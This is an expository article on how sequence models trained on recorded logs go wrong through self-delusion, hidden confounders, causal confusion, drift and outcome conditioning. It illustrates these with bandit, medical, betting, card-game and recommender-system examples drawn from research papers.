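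A small sequence model trained on these games can learn the ten fixed digits, but it has no way to determine the other five. When an expert flips one of the last five switches, that switch is then in the right position, whereas the model's own flips are only guesses. A model that treats its own flips as an expert's will predict that the lock will open once it has finished flipping, so it won't try other combinations.

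The researchers measured the delusion using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities that the lock would open and the model's predictions. This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers then let the model play, labelled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on these games.

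| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Trained further on its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | – | 0.05% |

A model that is certain of something would score 1.386 if the true probability were 25%, and about 0.177 if it were 84%. The further training therefore removed most of the overconfidence. It needed no expert, whereas counterfactual teaching, the remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose, requires one.

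The further training taught the model that its attempts often fail, but the model hardly got better at opening locks. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once, in turn, passes through 6 of the 32 possible settings and so opens 19% of locks by luck. Both models came close to this rate, which suggests that neither searched much further.

It's also unclear how much of the original overconfidence was self-delusion. Every game in the experts' log ended with an open lock, so a model that had learned only that games end in success, and inferred nothing about the code from its own moves, would be overconfident too. Training on failures would correct both errors. The experiment shows that feedback on a model's own attempts can repair its predictions in a game built to mislead it, but not that self-delusion is common elsewhere.

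### Telling self-delusion apart from similar errors

Self-delusion is easy to confuse with a biased estimate of an outcome, like the one in the infection example. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of a log of airline ticket sales. Fares and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program that learns from the log may conclude that higher fares increase sales. This estimate is wrong before the program sets any fares, so the error is not self-delusion.

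Self-delusion begins only when the system acts. In a game with a single move, such as the one with the boxes, both errors amount to using P(prize | a) in place of P(prize | do(a)). Over several moves the errors differ, because self-delusion affects what the system does next, even if the log contains no outcomes. Suppose a model is trained on taxi drivers' routes, but the log omits their destinations. At the first junction the model has no information about the destination and turns left at random. Drivers who turned left there were usually going to the airport, so the model treats its own turn as evidence that it is going there too and continues towards the airport.

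Causal confusion is a different error, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action rather than on what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds at a time and the camera takes ten images per second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then correct for 29 of the 30 images in which the driver is braking, and fails only on the first, before the light comes on. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because its light never comes on. Covering the dashboard makes the model learn to brake for pedestrians instead. The images contain everything the driver knew, so the error does not come from a hidden fact, as delusion does.

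De Haan and colleagues tested this by showing imitators the previous action in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted an expert's moves better in games it hadn't trained on, but it scored lower when it played. They also report an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where giving a model the car's recent path improved its predictions of the demonstrations. When that model drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4, although the results varied widely). As with the self-chosen ratings, testing on held-out data from the log doesn't reveal the problem. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict the effects of actions. In its artificial test, the model with the lowest prediction error had not learned where an action enters the system.

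An imitator can also fail simply because it drifts into unfamiliar situations, which engineers call covariate shift. Suppose a drone learns to fly through a forest from a pilot who always keeps well away from the trees. If a small mistake takes the drone close to a trunk, it has no demonstrations to follow there, so it is likely to make a larger mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how such errors can add up. If an imitator makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ rather than $T\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, $T\varepsilon$ is one mistake, while $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so the imitator could go wrong at every step.

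How bad the drift gets depends on the task. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce the expert's policy exactly, more demonstrations solve the problem. If it isn't, but the expert sometimes encounters every kind of situation the imitator will, Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator and the existing demonstrations can be enough. If neither condition holds, the imitator needs the expert's help again. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain imitation did very well on common research benchmarks, and argue that these are too easy to reveal the problems robots face in practice. Covariate shift is still an active research topic, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists it among the field's longstanding challenges.

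Researchers disagree about whether this failure is due to confounding. De Haan and colleagues describe the past state and action as a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the model can fully see both in the experiments, so there is no true confounding, and that the failures come from limited data or an inadequate model. This seems right for the brake light, since a model that fitted every image correctly would have to learn what makes drivers start braking. But if the camera couldn't see the pedestrian, the driver's reason for braking would be hidden from the model. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as hidden, so the same description covers both the brake light and the bandit.

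For someone who has to fix a system, it helps to ask whether more of the same data would solve the problem.

| Error | Example | Does it need a hidden fact? | Would unlimited data of the same kind cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcome estimate | Fares and sales in the holidays | Yes | No |
| Self-delusion | The five-armed bandit | Yes | No |
| Causal confusion | The brake light | No | Yes, if the data cover every situation |
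| Drift | The drone near a tree | No | Yes, if the model can reproduce the expert's policy |

The system's behaviour often doesn't reveal which error it is making. Self-delusion, causal confusion and drift can all lead an imitator to repeat its last action, which engineers call latching. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (2022), Swamy mentions cars that begin to turn and then keep turning in circles.

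### Made-up facts in language models

Writers usually know things about their subject that their text doesn't show. For example, someone who names the author of a research paper has probably seen the title page. A language model trained on such text learns, correctly, that the name is strong evidence of who wrote the paper.

Douglas and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Someone asks a model about a paper whose author it can't identify, and it happens to answer "Maxwell". This answer becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, so it may go on to explain how the paper relates to Maxwell's other work. Suppose the model had given five physicists a probability of 20% each, and that people who name an author in its training text are right 95% of the time. The model will then predict its next words as if Maxwell were 95% likely to be the author, although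 the correct probability is still 20%.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues show that a correct prediction would treat the user's words as evidence about what the user knows or wants, but not the model's own words. A model trained only to predict text doesn't make this distinction, because other people wrote all the text it learned from. In an example Ortega and colleagues invented, a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They report no experiment with language models.

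Self-delusion can't explain the first false statement in an answer. When the model produced the name "Maxwell" despite being uncertain, it had not yet written anything that could mislead it. The training text may instead contain the same mistake, or too little about the paper. There are also mathematical arguments that any language model must give some false answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) discusses these arguments and, as its title suggests, questions how much they matter in practice.

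Self-delusion better explains what happens after a model makes a false statement, when it adds detail to the statement or defends it. An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. The researchers interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about moves on a grid. At each point, they added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed that the model's second-choice move was correct, then made the model pick a move immediately. In 201 of the 240 cases, the added sentence named a different move from the one the model had eventually made without it.

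| Probability the model gave to its eventual move before the sentence | How often it switched to the move in the sentence |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The researchers also tried a neutral sentence and one that supported the model's first choice. The comparisons indicated that the added sentence's content mattered, not just the interruption.

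A single sentence with no observation behind it was therefore often enough to reverse a choice to which the model had assigned a very high probability. We would expect this from a model that treats its own text as a report from someone who has observed the situation, but the result has other explanations. Unlike a random pick in the bandit, a model's reasoning also contains the results of its earlier calculations, so relying on it is often sensible. The model also had to move immediately, so it could not check the claim. Moreover, the task involved choosing moves, and a model might treat invented facts differently.

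The experiment makes it plausible that self-delusion helps false answers grow, but it doesn't measure how much. A more direct test would vary whether the same false statement is presented to a model as its own earlier answer, the user's claim, or the output of a random generator. A model free of self-delusion would give the random statement no weight and its own earlier guess no more weight than the information behind it justified.

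The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may already reduce the problem. Developers usually train assistants further on their own answers, using people's ratings as feedback. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this has the same effect as training the padlock model on its failures, but they leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. The feedback is essential because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, if a model's answers just end up on the web and in the next model's training set, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes.

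### When observations reveal the hidden fact

The best reason not to worry about self-delusion is that it often corrects itself. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that when observations reveal enough about the hidden fact, conditioning and intervening lead to nearly the same predictions, and they expect many applications to be hardly affected. If the user pastes the paper into the conversation, the model can get the author's name from the first page instead of guessing. If the diner tells the app that she can't stand chilli, and people who don't love spice are 100 times as likely to say this as people who do, the app's estimated probability that she loves spice falls from 0.53 to about 0.01, even though it misread the earlier order.

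The hidden fact can also become clear gradually. In Swamy's example, a self-driving car's sensors miss a stop sign. At first the car can't know that it should stop, but after a few moments it could infer this from the other cars slowing down. An imitator must remember what has happened to make such an inference.

The bandit shows that informative observations aren't always enough. Its payouts identify the best arm if interpreted correctly, but they have to outweigh the false evidence from the imitator's own picks, which grows at the same time. Swamy and colleagues found that an imitator can do worse with a longer memory. In one simulation, a robot had to run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the imitator could see only whether it was going too fast or too slow. An imitator trained only on the expert's records did worse when it could see the last five steps than when it could see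 only the current one. Imitators also trained on the expert's corrections to their own attempts showed no such sharp decline. In a second simulation, the imitator learned the target speed after 200 steps. All the imitators then improved, but those trained with corrections improved the most. These results come from only four runs of each method, but they agree with the theory and with the driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe.

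Recovery also takes time, and the hidden fact must stay the same for long enough. Swamy and colleagues mostly consider facts that are fixed for a whole run, such as a target speed or the identity of the best arm. A brief event may leave the imitator nothing to learn from. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of an imitator that learns to drive from video without sound. The drivers in the video reacted to car horns, but knowing that a horn sounded a minute ago would not help the imitator work out whether one is sounding now.

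Their guarantee for imitators that train on their own attempts concerns average performance over a very long run, where early mistakes have little effect on the average, and it assumes that the imitator can recover from them. This is reasonable for songs or restaurant meals, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes or an evening. But the patients whose records trained the AI Clinician had an average of about 14 treatment decisions each, and some mistakes in intensive care are irreversible.

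## Asking the model for actions that lead to success

A model trained to imitate people copies their bad choices along with their good ones. If the log records how the choices turned out, an obvious fix is to train the model on the outcomes too, then ask it which action is likely given a good result. This method, called outcome conditioning, requires no theory of what causes what and hardly any change to the training, which probably explains much of its appeal.

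### Writing the result before the action

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) turned this idea into a general method for sequence models. The method rearranges the log so that each action follows its return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that run. During training, these totals are calculated from the log, since each run has already ended. To use the model, someone enters the total they want, and the model predicts an action. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward received.

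In their simplest example, the log contains random walks on a small network, and each step before the goal subtracts one point from the return. Although the walks were random, the model produced the shortest paths when the researchers requested the highest possible return from each node.

On nine sets of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation and 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method. When data were plentiful, though, imitating only the best runs often did as well, so much of the benefit may come from ignoring the bad ones. *RvS*, another paper from 2021, tried a much smaller and simpler network with the same kind of target. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this network matched the Decision Transformer on most tasks, which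 suggests that the target matters more than the type of model.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such a model learns if it has unlimited data. For a recorded history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$P(a \mid h, \text{success}) = P(a \mid h) \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid a, h)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}$$

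The first factor imitates the logged choices. The fraction raises the probability of actions that did better than average in the log and lowers the probability of the rest. Neither factor contains a do-operator, so the formula does not describe what would happen if someone else took the action.

### Assuming a healthier patient

In the infection example, giving everyone the drug would reduce the death rate to 10.4%, from 17.8% if no one received it. Suppose the log omits severity, and a hospital asks a model which treatment is likely given that the patient survives. Doctors gave the drug to 34% of the 1,000 patients. Of the 872 survivors, 266 (30.5%) had received it. Asking for survival therefore makes the model less likely to suggest a drug that saves lives. If the hospital samples treatments from these probabilities, 15.5% of patients die, slightly more than the 15.3% under plain imitation.

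Asking the model for actions that lead to survival fails because it also changes the mix of patients on which the prediction is based. Among all patients, 70% had a mild infection, compared with 77% among survivors. The model therefore predicts how doctors treat people who are less ill than the patient in question is likely to be.

Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that choosing a goal is itself an action, so it shouldn't count as evidence about hidden facts. They say a model that conditions on the goal suffers from a form of self-delusion. For example, typing "survived" at the start of a patient's record doesn't make the infection milder, so the model shouldn't treat the word as evidence of a mild infection.

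If the log includes severity, asking the model for survival works as intended. Among severely ill patients, 80% received the drug, and 85% of those who survived had received it, so asking for survival makes the model more likely to recommend the drug. In the restaurant, where the log omits taste, asking for a satisfied diner amounts to imitating the owner's curated log, and the model again favors the spicy dish.

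### Lucky bets

Outcome conditioning can also fail when nobody in the log had private knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between a bond that always earns £10 and a bet that wins £50 one time in five and loses £20 otherwise. The bet loses £6 on average. If half the people choose each option, the log contains 500 people who earned £10, 100 who won £50 and 400 who lost £20.

If someone asks the model for an action that leads to £50, it will recommend the bet every time, because only people who bet ever made £50. Those who follow the recommendation will lose £6 on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return selects actions whose best outcomes are high rather than actions whose average outcome is high.

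Requesting £10 would get the bond, but users usually won't know what amount to request. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum, although targets that are too high or too low make the model perform worse.

Asking for any profit is safer, but then the answer depends on how many people bet. When 500 people bet, 100 of the 600 profits came from bets, so the model suggests betting 17% of the time. If 900 had bet, 180 of the 280 profits would have come from bets. The model would then suggest betting 64% of the time, and someone who followed its suggestions would lose money on average.

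Sometimes no target makes the model reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that either win or lose, so the only possible targets are a win and a loss. Suppose the better action wins 90% of the time but only 10% of people choose it, and the other wins 10% of the time and everyone else chooses it. Both actions then supply the same number of wins, so a model asked for a win picks each half the time. It wins 50% of the time, when always choosing the better action would win 90%.

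Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem in trained models. In one of their games, a safe option always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles lose on average. They calculated that a model asked for a reward of 1 would gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. They also tested a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the player wins by making a tile worth 128. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve the outcome-conditioned model. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes a related problem in games against an opponent, where a high recorded return may be due to the opponent's weak play.

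Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the player did, while trying to exclude any information about how chance events turned out. It then replaces each run's result with the average for its group. In the bond example, all the bets would get the label −£6, including the 100 that won, so asking for the highest label would get the bond. In the game 2048, their model won about 80% of games, compared with about 60% for ordinary outcome conditioning.

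This is a good solution to the problem of luck if a model can learn to predict the environment reasonably well, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden facts. In the restaurant, averaging would label the spicy dish 0.83 and the mild one 0.78, and asking for the higher label would still get a stranger the wrong dish.

### Other people's later mistakes

An action can also look bad in a log because most people who took it went on to make mistakes. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

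Suppose the log comes from people who choose every card at random, so that all eight sequences are equally common.

| Cards played | Sequences | Chance of winning | Expected wins in eight games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A diamond first, then at least one heart | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A heart first, then anything | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

On average, three of the eight games are wins, and only one of those starts with a diamond. So

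$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 4/8 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A model asked for a win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always plays the other two diamonds, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued that way. The heart looks better only because the model's first prediction reflects how random players would finish the game, rather than how the model would. For the same reason, a model trained on beginners' cooking would steer a good cook away from soufflés, which beginners often get wrong.

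Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The model wins 2/3 of its games if it samples the first card from its predictions. If it always plays the more probable card, it starts with a heart and wins only half. Favoring the more probable action helped when imitating chess players, but it lowers the win rate here.

Further training on the model's own games corrects the mistake. In these games, a diamond on the first turn always leads to a win, and a heart leads to a win half the time. Each time we retrain the model on its own games and ask for a win again, the diamond's odds double, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

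They prove that this works more generally. Write $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ after $k$ rounds. Each round replaces the policy with the one found by conditioning on success:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_k}(a \mid s, \text{success})$$

If this continues indefinitely, the policies converge to an optimal one, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, the game has a fixed number of steps, and it always starts in the same state.
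- The policy can see the current state, which contains everything relevant to what happens next.
- The only reward is success or failure at the end, and its probability depends only on the last state and action.
- The original policy gives every action some probability in every state.

The theorem also assumes that each round of training reproduces the new policy exactly. The theorem covers luck as well as later mistakes. If 900 of the 1,000 people bet and we repeatedly ask for any profit, the probability of betting falls from 64% to 26% and then 7%. But someone has to place those bets. Trying out actions in this way is acceptable for card games and small sums, but not for untested treatments in intensive care. The guarantee also applies only to the user's definition of success, so if success means winning £50, the process will recommend the bet indefinitely.

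Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small sequence model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for a win, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, with the model always moving first, trained it further on them, and repeated the process. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model | Training on its own games | Score moving first | Score moving second |
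|---|---|---|---|
| No result requested | None | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| No result requested | One round | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| No result requested | Two rounds | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Win requested | None | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Win requested | One round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Win requested | Two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Asking the model for a win helped a lot, particularly when it moved second. Training it on its own games then raised its score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and almost all of the gain came in the first round.

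It's less clear that the improvement came from removing the incoherence. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much the model's moves change when they request a win. For games in which the model moved first, this measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Their theory predicts incoherence will vanish only in the limit. They also don't report what the same amount of extra training on ordinary games would have done. A perfect player would score close to 1 against a random opponent, so the model was still making plenty of mistakes.

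### Treating one's own action as news

Outcome conditioning resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected result given that one takes it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares this theory with causal decision theory. When assessing an action $a$, the evidential theory gives a hidden fact $s$ the probability $P(s \mid a)$, while the causal theory gives it $P(s)$, as in the back-door adjustment. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but the evidential theory advises against it because petting is evidence of having the parasite. The same reasoning would advise against the drug in the infection example when severity is missing from the log. Evidential decision theory therefore shares outcome conditioning's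 problem with hidden facts, but it avoids the other two problems. It compares the bet and the bond by their average results, regardless of how many people chose each, and so picks the bond. In the version for a series of decisions, agents assess an action by assuming that they will follow their own policy afterwards, so they would start the card game with a diamond. Treating one's action as evidence can also lead to better results. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, and people who do so usually end up richer than those who take both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

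### When the request is enough

In some settings, requesting a good result is all that's needed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on three conditions:

- **Coverage.** At least a share $\alpha$ of the runs in the log achieved the requested return, from every starting state.
- **Near-determinism.** The same action in the same state has the same result, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
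- **Consistency.** The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If $f$ is the requested return, $J$ is the average return the model achieves, and there are $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, then

$$E[f] - J \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

When outcomes don't depend on chance, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model achieves what the user requested. If the request equals the best achievable return, the model's policy is optimal, even if most people in the log chose badly. This explains the success with random walks, where any short path that worked once will work again. In the card game, later mistakes did harm because a heart led to a win only by chance.

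Near-determinism is hard to satisfy because unrecorded facts are indistinguishable from chance in the model's data. Two patients with identical records may take the same drug, and one may live while the other dies because their infections differ in severity. The log of infections therefore fails the condition, however predictable the disease is to a doctor. Even a little randomness can make the guarantee useless. With ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the shortfall is 12, while the largest possible return is 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in some problems the actual shortfall is within a constant factor of the bound.

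Coverage is hard to get when success takes many steps. If success requires ten good choices, and people make each of them one time in ten, only one run in ten billion will contain them all. Suppose one commuter found the fastest way to the station and another found the fastest train, but nobody did both. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine the two, but outcome conditioning generally can't, because it learns from the results of whole runs.

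Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to find a goal, using a log of random movements. When positions near the goal earned partial rewards, outcome conditioning worked well. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, most runs that reached it lost more than they gained, and the outcome-conditioned models never learned to get a positive return. The Decision Transformer did better than the other methods on 25 competent but imperfect human demonstrations of handling a pen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call outcome conditioning an excellent practical choice when its conditions hold, which seems fair for a game or a factory robot but doesn't cover most advice to people.

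### Targets in current recommenders

Outcome conditioning is nevertheless in commercial use. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by an e-commerce team at ByteDance, describes a recommender that first predicts whether the user's next interaction will be a purchase, how much the item will cost, and how new its category is to the user. It then generates items that match these predictions. Operators can shift the predictions, for example towards purchases, without retraining the model. The team calls this the single-step case of the Decision Transformer and notes that it avoids having to combine parts of different runs.

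With only a single step, the model also can't make later mistakes. But hidden facts remain a problem, because many purchases in the log came from people who had already decided to buy the item. The complete system raised the value of goods sold by 9.74%. Since it also replaced the separate models for finding and ranking items with one shared model, this figure doesn't show how much the conditioning contributed.

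Other recommenders set targets for a longer series of interactions. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (2025), for example, describes a system whose operator can change several objectives while it is running. Wang (2026) notes in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* that studies of these systems, some of which include live tests, show improved policies but don't isolate the effect of changing the target.

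Wang measured this effect in a small Decision Transformer trained on MovieLens histories to predict the genre of the next film a person would rate. The target was the sum of the next 20 ratings. Wang raised the target from a low value to a high one, either for the current film only or for all 20 positions in the recorded history.

| Positions changed | Change in the share of predictions that were crime films |
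|---|---|
| Current film only | +1.8 percentage points |
| All 20 positions | +23.6 percentage points |

The large change therefore required an artificial history in which every past moment had the same target. When Wang changed only the current target, the average rating of the films whose genre the model predicted correctly rose by 0.004 stars. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, even changing the target at all 20 positions had almost no effect.

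These results show that a model's predictions can change a lot when it is asked for better outcomes, even when there is no evidence that the outcomes would improve. They don't show that such recommenders fail in practice, because Wang's model chose among 18 genres rather than thousands of films, and the ratings cover only films that people had picked themselves.

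## Recommender systems trained on the records they produce

People can only pick from options they know about, and on a large platform a recommender decides much of what they see. The platform's log therefore depends on both what the system showed each user, which engineers call exposure, and what the user chose. The same two selections shaped LaunchCast's song ratings.

Suppose a food delivery app shows a curry to 900 of its 1,000 users and a noodle dish to the other 100. Ninety people order the curry and 30 order the noodles. (The numbers are invented.) A model trained on these orders learns that the next order is three times as likely to be curry. But only 10% of the people who saw the curry ordered it, compared with 30% for the noodles. For a user with history $h$,

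$$P(\text{taken} \mid h) = P(\text{shown} \mid h) \times P(\text{taken} \mid \text{shown}, h)$$

A log that records only orders does not distinguish items a user declined from items the user never saw. Suppose the log contains no noodle order for 970 users. Of these, 70 saw the noodles and declined them, and 900 never saw them.

### What a sequential recommender learns

A sequential recommender uses a user's earlier items to predict their next one. According to Khrylchenko and colleagues, the standard task for almost a decade has been to predict the next item that the user responds to positively. They object that this mixes up the chance that a system shows an item with the chance that the user likes it. A model learns one or the other depending on what engineers put in the training sequences.

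| Training sequences | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Everything the system showed | The previous recommender's choices |
| Only what the user took | Both selections multiplied together |
| Everything shown, with the user's response as a separate prediction | Each selection separately |

The first row describes the early training of OneRec, a system from the video app Kuaishou. OneRec is a generative recommender: it generates an item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates a word, instead of scoring a list of candidates. Each video's code has three parts, and the model trains on about 18 billion examples a day. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that at this stage the model fits only the videos that an older recommender showed, so it can't exceed that recommender's limits.

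Kuaishou's remedy is a second model that scores how much a given user would like a given video. OneRec generates 512 items for each user in a sample, and further training makes it more likely to generate the high-scoring ones. This lets it move away from the old recommender's choices. But the scoring model could only learn from responses to videos that people saw, so it must extrapolate when it scores a video that the old system would never have shown to such a user.

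Khrylchenko and colleagues use the approach in the last row of the table. Their model's input also includes which part of the music app each track came from, so it can distinguish a track someone searched for from one a recommender played. In live tests, the model raised total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood of a like by 6.37%.

A model's proposals usually pass through other models before anyone sees them. *TGR* (2026), a report from the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes a generative recommender called BARGE that produces 50 codes per request. A search then finds ten items close to each code, which gives about 480 distinct items. Other models rank and filter these, and users see about one in a hundred of the items BARGE submits. The next log therefore depends on every step in this chain.

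### Treating the recommendation as an action

If a log records what the system showed, a model can take the recommendation as an input. Smirnova (2018), in *Action-conditional Sequence Modeling for Recommendation*, tested this at the advertising company Criteo. An ordinary browsing model estimates $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$, the probability of the next item given the items visited so far. Smirnova's model also conditions on $a_t$, the list of items the site recommended at that point, so it estimates $P(x_{t+1} \mid a_t, x_{\le t})$.

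She used one log from news publishers' websites and one from online shops. When a user clicked on a recommendation, the ordinary model ranked the clicked item among its ten most probable 21.0% of the time in both logs. Adding the recommendations as an input raised this to 26.4% for the publishers and 28.8% for the shops. Across all events, the improvement was only about one percentage point, partly because clicks on recommendations made up 6.8% of events in the publishers' log and 1.5% in the shops' log.

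Recommendations affect what people click on next, but the model seems to use them poorly. Smirnova kept only lists in which the user had clicked on something, and cut each list to at most five items. A rule that put the listed items in its top ten should therefore have found nearly all of these clicks. Her model receives only an average of the listed items' representations, which may explain why it found fewer. Since the data leave out every list that users ignored, the model also can't learn when a recommendation fails.

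Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CSRec*, include the refusals. They write $S_t$ for the item that the system recommends at step $t$ and $D_t$ for the user's decision, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. For two recommendations to a given user, their formula is

$$P(D_2 \mid do(S_1, S_2)) = \sum_{d \in \{0,1\}} P(D_2 \mid S_2, D_1 = d)\, P(D_1 = d \mid do(S_1))$$

Suppose 40% of users accept the first recommendation. Half of them also accept the second, but only 20% of those who refuse the first do. The chance that a user accepts the second is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%. A model trained only on sequences of acceptances would predict 50%.

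The experiments are less convincing than the formula. In one, GPT-4 simulated 10,000 readers responding to book recommendations. CSRec predicted their decisions correctly 93.2% of the time, while the ordinary recommenders were right about 50% of the time on one version of the test and 24% on another. But the ordinary recommenders only rank items, so the researchers counted the top 50% of each ranking as predicted acceptances in the first version and the top 20% in the second. Random rankings would get almost exactly these scores if the simulated readers accepted about 93% of the books. In that case, a model that always predicted acceptance would match CSRec.

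In the other experiment, models predicted whether users would skip tracks in real Spotify listening sessions. On the 50% version of the test, CSRec was right 53.7% of the time and the ordinary recommenders 24% to 43%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the conversion from rankings to decisions probably suits the ordinary recommenders badly. More promisingly, a specialised model for predicting skips improved from 50.6% to 74.2% when the researchers combined it with their method.

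Liu and colleagues treat any log in which a recommender chose what users saw as showing the effects of interventions. That would be safe if the recommender had picked items at random. But Spotify's recommender picks tracks it predicts the user will like, so the factors behind its predictions might influence both the recommendation and the user's response.

### Whether a recommender's reasons are hidden

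There is a good argument that hidden confounding shouldn't be a problem for recommender systems. A confounder would have to influence the recommendation, and every influence on a recommendation is an input to the company's own software. A diner's stomach ache affects whether she orders the curry, but it can't have affected what the app showed her if the app had no data about it. Engineers who keep all the inputs can adjust for them, which nobody can do for a doctor's unrecorded impressions of a patient.

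Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, also at Criteo, accept this argument in principle in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025). But they argue that routine engineering brings the problem back, because a model often ignores an input that an earlier model used to choose recommendations. They illustrate this with an example that spans several days.

Suppose an app now recommends dishes at the restaurant with the spicy dish and the mild one, and the diners always accept. Half of the diners love spice, and the app knows which ones from a questionnaire. Each day's model learns from the previous day's log, and the app picks a dish at random one time in five so that it keeps learning about both.

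| Day | Does the model use taste? | Satisfaction in the log it learned from | Dish it favours | Satisfied diners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | – | Neither (all random) | 0.625 |
| 1 | No | Spicy 0.55, mild 0.70 | Mild | 0.685 |
| 2 | Yes | Separate figures for each taste | Whichever suits the diner | 0.805 |
| 3 | No | Spicy 0.83, mild 0.78 | Spicy | 0.565 |
| 4 | No | Spicy 0.55, mild 0.70 | Mild | 0.685 |

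After Day 2, the engineers drop the questionnaire because it is too much trouble and go back to the method that worked on Day 1. This time the method fails because the app mostly gave the spicy dish to people who love spice on Day 2, so the log has the same misleading frequencies as when diners chose for themselves. On Day 3 the app picks dishes without regard to taste, which makes the next log reliable again.

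Merkov and colleagues simulated a similar case with two features of five values each, ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples. The model used one feature throughout and dropped the other after Day 2. The click rate fell on Day 3 and recovered on Day 4.

Waiting a day isn't always enough. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. Suppose version A doesn't use data on taste, version B does, and the engineers retrain both every day on a combined log. B's recommendations continue to distort what A learns. In the restaurant, A would switch between the two dishes from day to day and satisfy an average of 62.5% of its diners, no better than random choice. If A learned only from its own log, it would satisfy 68.5%. The test would therefore overstate the benefit of the questionnaire as 18 percentage points instead of 12. In the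 simulation by Merkov and colleagues, A's loss also lasted throughout the test. Separate logs prevented it, but left each version with less data to learn from.

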